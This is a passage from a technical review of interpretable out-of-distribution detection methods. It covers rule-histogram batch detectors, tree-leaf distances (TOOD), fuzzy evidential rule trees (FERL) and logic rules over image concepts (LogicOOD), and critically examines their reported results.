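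4. Compare the new batch with every training batch.
5. Raise a flag for a metric if most of the new batch's values fall outside that metric's baseline.
6. Declare the batch OOD if at least one metric has raised a flag.

De Bernardi and colleagues used 50 training batches of 5,000 inputs, which make 1,225 pairs. Because one metric is enough to raise an alarm, the vote reduces misses but increases false alarms. The range also has a lower limit, so a batch that resembled the training batches more closely than they resemble each other would count as OOD. The range does not formally limit the false-alarm rate, which would require a different kind of argument.

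A second version handles several new batches at once and replaces weighted mutual information with rule-based information. For each rule, the detector fits one bell curve to the rule's shares in 39 of the training batches and another to its shares in the ten new ones. It then computes the probability of each new share, give or take one standard deviation, under both curves. Rule-based information is a ratio whose numerator uses the entropies of the new shares under their own curves. The denominator uses the training curves instead, and weights each rule by its probability under the new curve divided by its probability under the training curve. The ratio is 1 when the curves are identical and falls towards 0 as the new shares become improbable under the training curves.

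In an invented case with one rule, the rule's share averages 40% in the training batches, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the new batches have the same standard deviation but average 43%, a new share at that average gives a ratio of 0.19. At 50%, the ratio is 0.02. Rule-based information measures a change relative to the normal variation between batches, so a shift of only three points can produce a very low value.

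To compute the baseline, the method leaves out each of the 11 remaining training batches in turn and compares the other ten with the 39. Any two of these groups of ten share nine batches, so their values are bound to be close together. On the engine data, the baseline ranges only from 0.927 to 0.944. Ten new in-distribution batches could easily give a value outside this range, and a single such value raises the alarm.

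### Engines, platoons and tunnels

The first of three case studies uses NASA data on wear in aircraft engines. The data come in four sets, each from different machines. De Bernardi and colleagues trained a classifier on one set to predict whether an engine's remaining life was above or below a fixed limit, using seven features such as average core speed. They used the other three sets, here called a, b and c, as OOD data.

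The second study concerns platooning, in which vehicles drive in a close group and coordinate by radio. The classifier predicts whether braking by the leader will cause a collision, using six features: the number of vehicles, braking force, packet loss, initial distance, initial speed and communication delay. The training data have delays up to 0.4 seconds, and the OOD data have longer delays.

The third study is about detecting tunnelling, which hides other traffic inside requests to the internet's Domain Name System (DNS). The 12 features summarise packet sizes and response times. The hidden traffic came from a peer-to-peer application in the training data and from secure shell, a tool for remote login, in the OOD data.

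The table gives the ranges for each study. The rule-based information comes from the version with ten new batches, and the other columns come from the version with one new batch.

| Data | l1 | l2 | Weighted mutual information | Rule-based information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine baseline | 0.09–0.20 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.023–0.045 | 0.927–0.944 |
| Engine set a | 3.16–3.26 | 1.05–1.06 | 0.291–0.297 | 0 |
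| Engine set b | 1.16–1.40 | 0.30–0.34 | 0.159–0.179 | 0.040–0.041 |
| Engine set c | 3.16–3.26 | 1.05–1.06 | 0.290–0.297 | 0 |
| Platooning baseline | 0.02–0.12 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.886–0.926 |
| Longer delays | 3.80–3.90 | 1.37–1.39 | 0.51–0.73 | 0.024–0.025 |
| DNS baseline | 0.002–0.090 | 0.002–0.047 | 0.01–0.15 | 0.821–0.972 |
| Secure shell | 1.63–1.77 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.73–0.96 | 0 |

No OOD range of l1 distances overlaps its baseline range. Even for engine set b, the closest case, the smallest OOD distance is almost six times the largest baseline value. Plain mutual information did worse in the platooning study, where its OOD range of 0.04 to 0.97 overlapped the baseline range of 0.87 to 2.73 and it missed 8% of the OOD batches.

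The engine study also compares these distances with the classifier's errors. On new data from the training set's engines, the classifier missed 22% of the faults and gave a false warning for 18% of the healthy cases. On set b the figures were 27% and 18%, so it worked almost as well. On sets a and c, which had the largest distances, it missed 99.9% of the faults and gave almost no false warnings, because it called nearly everything healthy.

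De Bernardi and colleagues propose using the distance to place new data in the zones of a European Union Aviation Safety Agency scheme, which separates unfamiliar conditions in which a system still works from those in which it gives wrong answers. This would be very useful, since an alarm alone doesn't distinguish set b from set a. But the evidence comes from only three sets, two of which gave almost identical results, and it doesn't establish the distance at which the classifier stops working.

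The link between distance and error is also partly built in, because the classifier's predictions depend on which rules fire. If the rules that predict a fault stop firing, the histogram changes and the fault predictions disappear. The detector will miss a change that doesn't affect the rules' shares, such as a disease that no feature records, even if the change makes the predictions wrong.

### Why the perfect scores prove little about the rules

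With batches of 5,000, neither version of the method had any misses in the five comparisons. De Bernardi and colleagues compared this result with those of standard detectors that judged single inputs from the original features. Some of these detectors did very badly. A nearest-neighbour detector trained without OOD data missed 94% of the secure-shell inputs and 96% of those from engine set b. An autoencoder missed 62% and 47%, respectively.

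They suggest that the rules make the difference because the two distributions separate in the space the rules provide. When they gave the standard detectors histograms of rule hits over whole batches, those detectors had no misses either. But this experiment changed two things at once, replacing the original features with rule hits and single inputs with batches of 5,000.

Batching alone might be enough to separate in-distribution from OOD data, without any rules. In the DNS study, the autoencoder flagged 14.7% of in-distribution inputs and 38.3% of OOD inputs. That is poor for single inputs, but in batches of 5,000 it means about 735 flags against 1,915. If the inputs are independent, each count would vary by only about 25 to 35 by chance, so counting flags would separate the batches perfectly. Two further experiments could settle whether the rules are needed, one on single inputs described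 by the rules they satisfy and one on batches described by averages of the original features. Nearly every method reached a perfect score on the histograms, so the results also give no reason to prefer the new metrics to an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector.

Platooning is a particularly weak test because the two datasets differ by a threshold on the delay, one of the six features. A box built from the training data would have an upper limit on delay of about 0.4 seconds and would flag nearly every OOD input as soon as it arrived, with "delay too long" as the explanation. De Bernardi and colleagues do not test this range check, but they do show that the nearest-neighbour detector, without OOD training data, missed only 0.16% of single inputs while flagging at most 5% of in-distribution ones. They point out that their algorithm is not given delay as the key feature, but a range check would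 not need that information either.

The false-alarm results are harder to interpret because the preprint's table and text are inconsistent. The table lists a false-positive rate of 0% for the single-batch version in all five comparisons, but the text says this version has some false positives in the same table. It attributes them to the smaller amount of new data and to the voting rule, under which one metric is enough to raise an alarm. The journal version repeats this sentence and adds that false positives become more frequent with fewer than 50 training batches, but gives no figures.

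The 0% false positive rate may also result from how it was measured. The paper defines a false positive as a training batch that the detector flags. The baseline runs from the smallest to the largest distance between training batches, so if the researchers scored the same batches they used to set it, no distance could fall outside it and the rate had to be 0%. A convincing test would use in-distribution batches that were not used to set the baseline.

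### Delay and batch size

De Bernardi and colleagues use a sliding window, which adds each new input and drops the oldest, so the batch detector doesn't have to wait for 5,000 new inputs before each decision. To test how quickly the detector reacts, they filled the window with in-distribution data and then fed in OOD inputs one at a time.

For engine set a, weighted mutual information moved away from its baseline after at least 200 OOD inputs, when they made up 4% of the window. Engine set b took longer. The average histogram moves in proportion to the share of the window that is OOD. When the whole window is OOD, it moves an l1 distance of about 1.3 for set b and 3.2 for set a, so set b should need about two and a half times as many OOD inputs to move as far. The measure also responded more slowly with windows of 10,000 inputs than with windows of 5,000.

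A delay of 200 inputs may not matter when monitoring slow wear in a fleet of engines, but it is a serious drawback if the first unfamiliar input can cause a crash. Rare OOD inputs may never trigger an alarm. Ten inputs like those in set a, in a window of 5,000, would move the l1 distance by about 0.006, while the baseline extends to 0.20. A system that must judge each input as it arrives needs a single-input detector, such as one built from fuzzy rules.

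Shortening the window can cause false alarms, as in the engine study, where windows of 1,000 produced many false positives on in-distribution data. De Bernardi and colleagues conclude that the window should match the size of the training batches. Smaller batches have more sampling error, so the typical difference between a batch of 1,000 and one of 5,000 is √3, or about 1.7, times the difference between two batches of 5,000. A distance of 0.145, in the middle of the engine baseline, would become 0.25, above the upper limit of 0.20. Setting a new baseline with batches of 1,000 would reduce these false alarms, but its wider range would make small changes harder to detect.

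### Comparing the leaves that inputs reach

An ensemble of decision trees offers another way to judge a batch. *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, a 2024 preprint by researchers at two US universities and the Food and Drug Administration, calls its method TOOD. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a rule, namely the conditions on the path to it. TOOD does not count how often each leaf occurs. Instead, it measures how often the new inputs end up in different leaves from one another:

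1. Train a forest of trees on the labelled training data.
2. Pass each new input through every tree and record the leaf it reaches. With 500 trees, each input becomes a list of 500 leaf numbers.
3. For each pair of new inputs, compute the Hamming distance, here the share of trees in which the two inputs reach different leaves.
4. Average each input's distance from all the other new inputs. A low average indicates OOD data.

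Low averages indicate OOD data because the trees place their splits where the training data are. In-distribution inputs fall on both sides of these splits and spread over many leaves, while inputs far from the training data tend to fall on the same side of each split and end up in a few leaves.

Suppose a tree for the clinic splits patients at age 50 and at 22 mg, and a quarter of them reach each of its four leaves. Two random clinic patients then reach different leaves with probability 3/4. With K equally likely leaves, this probability is (K − 1)/K, which approaches 1 as K grows. Four-year-olds on 10 mg would all reach the leaf for younger patients on low doses, so the average distance between them would be 0.

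The preprint states a theorem that the distance is always 0 when the training and OOD data occupy regions whose convex hulls do not overlap. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the data. The theorem is wrong as stated. For example, adults aged 18 to 90 on 60 to 80 mg all lie outside the clinic's data, but the split at age 50 still separates the younger ones from the older ones, so many pairs have a distance above 0. The proof assumes that no split can pass through the OOD region, but a split on age applies at every dose. The conclusion holds if, in every feature, all the OOD inputs lie beyond the training range on the same side.

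Another result in the preprint shows why OOD data are harder to separate from in-distribution data when there are many features. It assumes that the training data are spread evenly over an n-dimensional cube, and that the OOD data have the same shape but lie further along every axis by a fraction s of the cube's width. With very fine splits, the expected distance between two OOD inputs is 1 − s^(2n), compared with nearly 1 for in-distribution inputs. For s = 0.9, where the two ranges overlap by only a tenth on each feature, the distance is 0.34 with two features, 0.88 with ten and practically 1 with a hundred. With a hundred features, the OOD group therefore looks just as scattered as an in-distribution one. The preprint's simulations with 5 to 100 dimensions showed the same loss of separation.

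### How well the leaf method works

TOOD did very well on data that differed greatly from the training data. When one table of bank-marketing, diabetes or electricity records was in-distribution and another table or random numbers served as OOD data, the AUROC was between 97.4% and 100%. For five collections of news, reviews and questions, it was between 93.7% and 100%. When trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, TOOD reached at least 99.8% on most other image sets and 95.8% on handwritten Japanese characters. It reached only 48.7%, about chance, on QMNIST, a second set of digits very like the first, but this is arguably the right result because there may be hardly any difference to detect.

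The results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, are more informative. In-distribution images count as positive here, so FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted. The last two columns give the AUROC after the researchers randomly shuffled the training labels and after an attack made small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels of test images, respectively.

| OOD images | AUROC | FPR95 | AUROC, shuffled labels | AUROC, attack |
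|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.4% | 2.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 97.6% | 10.9% | 97.1% | 91.1% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 98.6% | 5.9% | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| STL-10 (similar to CIFAR-10) | 83.2% | 46.2% | 53.9% | 69.0% |

The preprint concludes from results like those in the first three rows that the labels matter little, since trees trained on random labels still divide up the space. STL-10 is an exception, as the AUROC fell almost to chance without meaningful labels. The trees need class information to tell near-OOD images apart. The attack also had more effect than the preprint's claim of robustness suggests, raising the FPR95 on Places365 from 10.9% to 44.4%.

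Averaged over six OOD sets without STL-10, TOOD's AUROC was 99.1% for CIFAR-10 and 94.2% for CIFAR-100, which has more classes. The best neural detector reached 98.9% and 88.5%. But the comparison is unfair to the neural detectors in two ways. TOOD scored each image by comparing it with the rest of a group of 500, while the usual versions of those detectors score one image at a time. The forest also used features from an autoencoder, which the researchers trained for three passes over the CIFAR training images and then for 30 passes over each test set. The autoencoder therefore learned its features partly from the OOD images that TOOD was meant to detect. The results on tables, texts and digits do not have this second problem.

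The preprint calls TOOD interpretable because each tree consists of readable conditions. For tabular data, any single tree is readable, but the forest has 100 of them. For images, the forest has 500 trees, and their conditions refer to an autoencoder's unnamed features. The low average itself shows only that the inputs reach similar leaves.

Patients in a group can also be similar to each other without being OOD. If the clinic saw only 30-year-olds on 10 mg one morning, their average distance on the four-leaf tree would be 0, and TOOD would flag them even though they are ordinary patients. TOOD can also miss a change in proportions. If 80% of patients reach one leaf and 20% another, two random patients reach different leaves with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the probability is the same if the proportions are reversed. Plain mutual information has the same weakness with reordered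 histograms. An l1 comparison with the training data would detect the reversal, with a distance of 1.2.

Mixed groups are also a problem, because OOD inputs get low averages only when most of the group is OOD. Suppose 25 of 500 inputs are OOD and those 25 all reach the same leaf in every tree, while the other 475 are spread over other leaves. Each of the 25 then differs from 475 of the other 499 inputs, so its average is 0.95. In-distribution averages for images are close to 1, so the difference is small. A threshold of 0.5, which the preprint uses in its introductory example, would classify all 25 as in-distribution.

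## Fuzzy rule trees that report missing evidence

Every input to an ordinary decision tree reaches a leaf, however far it lies from the training data, because the outer leaves extend without limit. Suppose a tree for the first section's clinic has a leaf "dose above 30" that holds 200 training patients, of whom 180 had the side effect. The tree's probability for a class is that class's share of the training inputs in the leaf, so it gives a new patient a 90% probability of the side effect whether the dose is 35 mg, 58 mg or 5,800 mg. In *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) attribute the overconfidence of random forests on OOD inputs to these unlimited leaves.

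A distant input gets a confident answer only if it lands in a leaf where one class dominates. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) suggests that with boosted trees, which are ensembles built in sequence, OOD inputs often land in leaves with mixed classes. Either way, the probability reflects the training patients in the leaf and doesn't show how far the new patient is from them. Comparing several models can help, although a person can no longer read the resulting group of ensembles. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) found that an uncertainty measure available only from a group of boosted models detected OOD inputs far better than total uncertainty did.

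Another remedy is to record where each leaf's training data lay. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (2022) puts a box around the training data in each leaf and treats inputs that reach the leaf but fall outside the box as a separate case. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) measures how far an input lies from the centre of the leaf's training data. Past a threshold distance, the tree gradually replaces the leaf's constant prediction with one from a model whose uncertainty grows with distance.

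Fast Evidential Rule Learning (FERL) builds the limit into the rule conditions. Javier Fumanal-Idocin and Javier Andreu-Perez of the University of Essex describe it in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, an August 2026 preprint.

### Graded conditions with outer limits

A fuzzy condition holds to a degree between 0 and 1, known as its membership. To place a split, the larger versions of FERL resample the training data 25 times and find the best cut in each resample. The threshold θ is the median of these cuts. The half-width h is proportional to the median distance of the cuts from θ, so the condition is more gradual where the data leave the right cut uncertain. The membership of the lower branch is

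μ(x) = (θ + h − x) / 2h, cut off at 0 and 1

and the upper branch gets 1 − μ(x). If the clinic's tree splits at 22 mg with h = 2, a patient on 23 mg belongs to the lower branch with degree 0.25 and to the upper branch with degree 0.75. Below 20 mg or above 24 mg, one branch gets everything.

Each split also has a factor g that provides the outer limit. It equals 1 while the tested feature is inside the range of the training inputs at that split, and falls to 0 as the feature moves away from that range. The firing strength φ of a leaf is the product of all memberships and factors on the path to it. For an input inside every range, the strengths of all the leaves add up to 1. For other inputs, some strength goes missing:

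1 − Σ φ (over leaves) = Σ φₒ × (1 − gₒ) (over splits)

Here φₒ is the strength that arrives at split o. Each term on the right belongs to one split, and each split uses one feature, so a user can see which feature caused the loss.

The preprint's main text describes the margin over which g falls as small, but in the supplement the default margin is as wide as the training range. The clinic's doses run from 4 to 40 mg, a width of 36. If g falls in a straight line, patient J's 58 mg gives g = 0.5 at a first split on dose, and g doesn't reach 0 until 76 mg. The four-year-old is 14 years below an age range that is 72 years wide, which gives g = 0.81. No child could bring g to 0, because that would take an age of −54. Later splits on the same feature have narrower ranges and remove more strength, but if the tree never tests a feature, no value of that feature removes any.

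### From firing strength to ignorance

A probability distribution has to divide 100% among the individual classes, even when there is no evidence for any of them. Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for combining evidence, also allows belief to be assigned to a set of classes. The amount assigned is called mass, and mass on the set of all classes, Θ, stands for "I don't know". FERL turns each leaf's strength φ and class distribution p into masses:

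m({c}) = φ × p(c) for each class c, and m(Θ) = 1 − φ

A leaf that fires at full strength therefore passes on its class distribution unchanged, while one that hardly fires assigns almost all its mass to ignorance. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata, 2025) had already used this conversion for fuzzy rules. *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning* (Tong, Xu and Denœux, 2021) introduced an earlier neural version, in which the strength falls with distance from learned reference points, so most of the mass goes to Θ when an input is far from all of them.

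To combine the leaves, FERL uses Dempster's rule, which multiplies their masses together, discards the part where they contradict each other and rescales the rest. Before rescaling, the result is

u(Θ) = Π (1 − φₒ)

u(c) = Π (1 − φₒ + φₒ pₒ(c)) − u(Θ)

where Π multiplies over the leaves. Dividing by Z, the sum of all these terms, gives the final masses, and the final m(Θ) is the model's ignorance.

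In an invented example, two leaves have class distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). The patient on 23 mg activates them with strengths 0.25 and 0.75, while an input far outside the training ranges activates them with 0.02 and 0.05.

| | Patient on 23 mg | Distant input |
|---|---|---|
| u(Θ) | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188 | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 |
| u(class 1) | 0.975 × 0.40 − 0.188 = 0.203 | 0.998 × 0.96 − 0.931 = 0.027 |
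| u(class 2) | 0.775 × 0.85 − 0.188 = 0.471 | 0.982 × 0.99 − 0.931 = 0.041 |
| Z | 0.861 | 0.999 |
| Ignorance | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Final mass on classes 1 and 2 | 0.24 and 0.55 | 0.03 and 0.04 |

To give a single answer, FERL splits the ignorance equally among the classes. This gives class 2 a probability of 66% for the patient and 51% for the distant input. FERL can also return the set of all classes whose mass is within m(Θ) of the largest. This set contains only class 2 for the patient but both classes for the distant input, which amounts to abstaining.

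### What ignorance responds to

The adult patient on 23 mg is inside every training range, so the ignorance of 0.22 comes entirely from being close to a threshold. If the four-year-old's remaining strength of 0.81 all goes to one leaf, the child's ignorance is only 0.19, so ranking by ignorance makes the child look slightly more familiar than the adult. Total firing strength ranks them correctly, since it is 1 for the adult and 0.81 for the child.

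In a test in the supplement, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez switched the outer limits on and off in the same fitted trees, using inputs outside the training ranges of seven datasets as OOD data. Without the limits, ignorance had an AUROC of 23.2%, far worse than chance. This is probably because a distant input is far from every threshold, so one leaf fires at full strength and leaves no ignorance, whereas many in-distribution inputs lie near a threshold and so leave some. With the limits, the AUROC was 98.6% for ignorance and 99.3% for total strength. Accuracy on in-distribution data barely changed, from 82.00% to 81.99%.

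Those OOD inputs were probably very easy to detect. Their total strength averaged 7.3%, and with such a wide margin, strength falls that low only when an input is far outside one range or outside several. The test therefore shows that the mechanism works on far OOD inputs, but it doesn't measure how well it works on inputs only slightly outside a range, like the four-year-old.

The amount of ignorance also depends on how many nodes the method counts as evidence. Dempster's rule treats its sources as independent, and adding a source can never increase ignorance. Two sources that each support class 1 with strength 0.5 leave an ignorance of 0.25, and ten leave 0.001, even if all ten repeat the same evidence. Nodes on the same path through a tree largely repeat each other because they share training data. In Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's largest trees, average ignorance was 22.9% when they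 used only the leaves and 0.07% when they combined all the nodes. Accuracy was also higher with only the leaves. A more cautious rule designed for overlapping evidence raised ignorance to 37.2%, but accuracy dropped from 83.2% to 69.6%. Ignorance therefore can't be read as a probability, and any threshold on it has to be set using calibration data.

FERL's answers do become more cautious on noisy data when they take ignorance into account. On seven datasets, the researchers added random noise of one standard deviation to every feature, which cut accuracy to 50.2%. They compared two ways of producing sets of classes from the same trees, both adjusted on held-back data to include the true class 90% of the time. After the noise was added, sets based on ordinary probabilities still averaged about 1.1 classes and included the true class 55.0% of the time. Sets that took ignorance into account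 grew from an average of 1.4 classes to 4.1 and included the true class 77.3% of the time. Some of that gain comes simply from the sets being larger, but their growth is also a useful warning.

The difference was much smaller for a milder change, in which the researchers hid one feature from the classifier, trained it on examples from the lower half of that feature's range, and tested it on examples from the upper half. The two kinds of set included the true class 69.7% and 66.7% of the time, and the ignorance-based sets averaged only 1.4 classes.

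### How stable the output is

In an ordinary tree, moving a dose from 22.0 to 22.1 mg can reverse the answer. FERL's output changes gradually, and the preprint proves a limit on how fast. Let B(x) be the list of class probabilities after FERL has shared out the ignorance. For two inputs x and x′ at which Z is at least τ,

total change in B ≤ (κ K D λ / τ) × (largest change in any feature)

K is the largest number of nodes combined for one input, D is the depth of the tree, λ is the steepest slope of any membership, and κ depends only on the number of classes. Shallow trees with gradual conditions therefore have the most stable output.

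A second result gives a distance within which the predicted class cannot change. It holds inside the training ranges for a simpler prediction, the average of the leaves' class distributions weighted by leaf strength. If Δ is the gap between the two highest class probabilities and L is the largest sum of 1/h along any path, the class stays the same as long as every feature moves by less than Δ/(2L).

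For the patient on 23 mg, the averaged probabilities are 37.5% and 62.5%, so Δ = 0.25. With a single split and h = 2, L is 0.5, which guarantees that the prediction stays the same for dose changes of less than 0.25 mg. This is cautious, since it would take a reduction of 0.71 mg to change the class. If more than half of the resamples choose the same cut, there is no guarantee, because the formula for h gives 0, the gradual condition turns into a step, and L is infinite.

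These results concern small measurement errors and do not show that FERL detects OOD inputs. A model's output can vary smoothly and still be overconfident on OOD inputs. The result for OOD inputs is much weaker: if no leaf fires, all the mass goes to Θ.

### A second signal for new classes

Inputs from a new class often lie inside all the training ranges, as does Patient G, the 40-year-old on 31 mg with a different disease. Every factor g is 1, and the patient's dose and age are well away from the thresholds, so one leaf fires fully and ignorance is 0. The training data contain plenty of evidence about patients of that age on that dose, but it comes from people with another disease.

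FERL's second signal uses the features that the path did not test. For each node, it stores the mean and standard deviation of every such feature among the training inputs that reached the node, weighted by how strongly they reached it. This is a Gaussian (bell-curve) model with no correlations. The distance of a new input from node o is

dₒ(x) = √( Σ ((xⱼ − mean of feature j) / (standard deviation of feature j))² )

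where the sum runs over the untested features. The OOD score, which the preprint calls a residual, is the average of these distances weighted by firing strength.

Suppose the clinic also records heart rate and blood pressure, but its tree uses neither. In patient G's leaf, heart rate averages 72 with a standard deviation of 8, and systolic blood pressure averages 120 with a standard deviation of 12. Patient G has a heart rate of 104 and a systolic blood pressure of 126. These are 4 and 0.5 standard deviations from their means, so the distance is √(16 + 0.25), or 4.03. Heart rate accounts for 98% of the squared distance, and FERL can report it as the unusual feature.

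The explanation is readable, but the alarm no longer comes from a broken rule. The rules only select which group of training patients the new patient is compared with. Within that group, the score, like a single box, doesn't account for correlation between features or flag values in the gap between two clusters.

### Results on tables

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested the residual on the 12 datasets in their benchmark that have more than two classes. They left out each class in turn, trained on the rest and used the left-out class as OOD data. In the preprint, they describe ignorance alone as uninformative in this test. The table shows averages across datasets, with standard deviations after the ± sign. The last column is the share of new-class inputs that each detector rejected at a threshold set to accept 95% of known-class inputs.

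| Detector | AUROC | New class rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FERL, largest version | 77.7% ± 10.7 | 36.5% |
| FERL, medium | 76.1% ± 11.3 | 31.8% |
| FERL, compact | 67.4% ± 7.2 | 24.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 77.4% ± 13.9 | 31.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.4% ± 13.2 | 30.7% |
| Isolation forest | 70.3% ± 11.3 | 25.5% |
| Classifier's own uncertainty | 54.2% ± 7.6 | 4.0% |

The Mahalanobis detector measures an input's distance from the centre of each known class. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags an input as unusual if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest.

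FERL's lead of 0.3 points over nearest-neighbour distance is tiny compared with the variation between datasets, and the preprint reports no significance test for it, so the two are best regarded as tied. Matching a good detector while also identifying the unusual features is still a respectable result, but even FERL's largest version accepted 63.5% of the new-class inputs.

Smaller trees are easier to read but were worse at detection. Across the preprint's full benchmark of 30 datasets, the compact trees averaged 6 rules and the largest averaged 143. A person could check a compact tree in a few minutes, but the compact trees did worse on new classes than all three dedicated detectors. The larger trees may have done better because more leaves give smaller and more uniform comparison groups.

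The near-OOD result relies mainly on a statistical distance, and we can't tell from the preprint how much the tree contributes. The supplement tests the outer limits only on inputs outside the training ranges, and no experiment compares ignorance, the residual and a combination of the two on new classes. Another useful test would be to compute the same distances within groups from a simple clustering algorithm. If those distances did equally well, the near-OOD result would not depend on the rules.

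### Results on birds and animals

For images, a neural network first estimates the probability of each named attribute, and FERL builds its tree on those probabilities. The researchers used one set of photographs of 200 bird species and another of 50 kinds of animal described by 85 attributes. They divided the classes into five groups and removed one group at a time before training either the network or the tree. All the detectors received the same attribute probabilities.

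| Detector | Birds: AUROC | Birds: new classes rejected | Animals: AUROC | Animals: new classes rejected | Animals: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERL, largest version | 68.2% | 10.2% | 86.2% | 57.2% | 75.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 70.2% | 13.5% | 88.0% | 56.2% | 54.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 70.5% | 13.6% | 88.2% | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Isolation forest | 58.8% | 8.5% | 81.8% | 39.1% | 78.6% |

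On birds, FERL did slightly worse than the two distance-based detectors, and none of the four detectors was good enough to rely on. New bird species share most of their attributes with known ones, so they are near-OOD inputs.

On animals, FERL rejected the most new classes but had a much worse FPR95 (75.8%) than the two distance-based detectors. The preprint does not state which class is positive, but the figures are consistent only if it is the OOD class. If known animals were the positive class, FERL would accept 75.8% of new animals when it accepts 95% of known ones. In fact it rejects 57.2% of new animals at about that setting, so it accepts only 42.8%. To catch 95% of new animals, FERL would therefore have to flag about 76% of the known ones, compared with 54% for nearest-neighbour distance. FERL is a reasonable choice for someone who can tolerate few false alarms, but a poor one for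 someone who must catch nearly every new class.

The animal figures may also overstate every detector's performance. The attribute network started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many of the same animals, so some of the "new" classes were not entirely new to it.

FERL's claimed advantage over the distance-based detectors is that it can name the unusual attributes. However, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances on the same attribute probabilities could also be broken down by attribute, at least approximately. None of the preprint's experiments tests whether the attributes FERL names are the ones that distinguish the new class. An attribute can also look unusual because the network predicted it incorrectly.

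## Logical rules over concepts recognised in images

A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 raw features, one for each primary colour in each pixel. A box over these features would be nearly useless for traffic signs. Photographs of signs vary in lighting, weather and angle, so almost every pixel is very dark in some training images and very bright in others, and its limits have to span nearly the whole range. The box would accept a blue stop sign because the training data include other blue signs. It also couldn't require a sign to be an octagon, because that shape is a relation among hundreds of pixels and the box limits each pixel separately.

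### Checking a sign against traffic regulations

LogicOOD, the detector by Kirchheim and colleagues, first passes the image through several neural networks, each of which identifies one concept. For German traffic signs, one network picks one of 43 sign classes, a second picks the colour and a third picks the shape. A logic program then checks the three answers against rules such as

class = stop sign → colour = red and shape = octagon

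where the arrow means "implies". An image breaks this rule only if the first network answers "stop sign" and the other two do not answer "red" and "octagon". All other images satisfy it, including a photograph of a dog that the first network classifies as a speed limit.

Each class has one rule, which fixes its colour and shape, so only 43 of the 1,720 possible combinations of answers are valid. The rules come from traffic regulations, whereas FERL learned its conditions on attributes from the training images. Nobody had to label colours and shapes by hand, because the class of a real sign determines both.

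LogicOOD gives the highest outlier score to any image that breaks a rule. If the networks' answers are consistent, the score depends on how uncertain their predictions are. In one example, the class network classified an unrelated image as a "priority road" sign with 100% confidence. The other networks detected a red square, but priority road signs are yellow, so LogicOOD rejected the image and could give the reason. It accepted another unrelated image because the networks detected a blue circle, which is consistent with the predicted "keep left" sign.

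Kirchheim and colleagues argue that such rules can only improve detection, because they exclude regions that the training distribution never reaches. This is true of an image's actual colour and shape, but the detector checks the networks' predictions, so a real sign can break a rule because one network made a mistake. For example, the class network labelled a partly hidden sign "keep right" with 96% confidence, but the other networks predicted "square" and "yellow", so LogicOOD rejected it. The rejection counts as a false alarm, although it would have been useful because the predicted class was wrong.

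The more networks there are, the more likely it is that at least one makes such a mistake. If each network is correct on 98% of images and their errors are independent, three networks are all correct on 94% of images, and eight on only 85%. Kirchheim and colleagues used eight networks for photographs of 16 kinds of primate, with rules from an existing hierarchy of concepts, such as "every gibbon is a lesser ape" and "no ape is a monkey". Adding the rules lowered the AUROC from 95.9% to 92.2%. The class network misclassified 18.6% of all in-distribution images but 46.8% of those the rules rejected. With 33 kinds of fruit and only two concepts, type and colour, the rules raised the AUROC slightly, from 98.2% to 98.5%.

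Adding a rule cannot make LogicOOD accept an image that it previously rejected. Kirchheim and colleagues conclude that adding rules makes the system less usable but not less safe. But in practice, people may switch off a detector that rejects too many real signs.

### Giving each rule a weight

Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, replace strict rejection with weights. A Markov logic network assigns a probability to each combination z of answers:

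P(z) = exp(Σ wᵢφᵢ(z)) / Z

Here φᵢ(z) is 1 if the combination satisfies rule i and 0 if not, wᵢ is the rule's weight, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training chooses weights that make the answers for in-distribution images as probable as possible. Because Z is the same for every image, the outlier score can leave it out:

rule score = −Σ wᵢφᵢ(z)

The stop-sign rule received a weight of about 4.89. If two combinations differ only in whether they satisfy this rule, the one that satisfies it is about 133 (e^4.89) times as probable under the model.

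The rule score doesn't include a neural detector's measure of how unusual the image is, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier combine the two. They convert the neural detector's score to s, the estimated share of in-distribution images that score at least as high. A typical image might have an s of 0.60, while an s of 0.05 means that only 5% of in-distribution images are rated at least as unusual. The final score is the rule score multiplied by s.

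The following example uses the reported weight for stop signs and two invented weights. The second rule, "a yield sign is a red triangle", has a weight of 3.20. The third rule, "every red sign is an octagon", is false and has a weight of −0.80.

| Image | Broken rule | Rule score | Final score, s = 0.60 | Final score, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagonal stop sign | none | −7.29 | −4.37 | −0.36 |
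| Blue octagonal stop sign | stop sign | −2.40 | −1.44 | −0.12 |
| Red triangular yield sign | red signs are octagons | −8.09 | −4.85 | −0.40 |

For the red stop sign, the rule score is −(4.89 + 3.20 − 0.80) = −7.29. Making the sign blue breaks the first rule and raises the score by 4.89, to −2.40. Kirchheim and Ortmeier explain detections by tracing this increase to the broken rule. But this explanation is exact only for the rule score. In the final score, breaking the rule adds 2.93 if s is 0.60 and 0.24 if s is 0.05.

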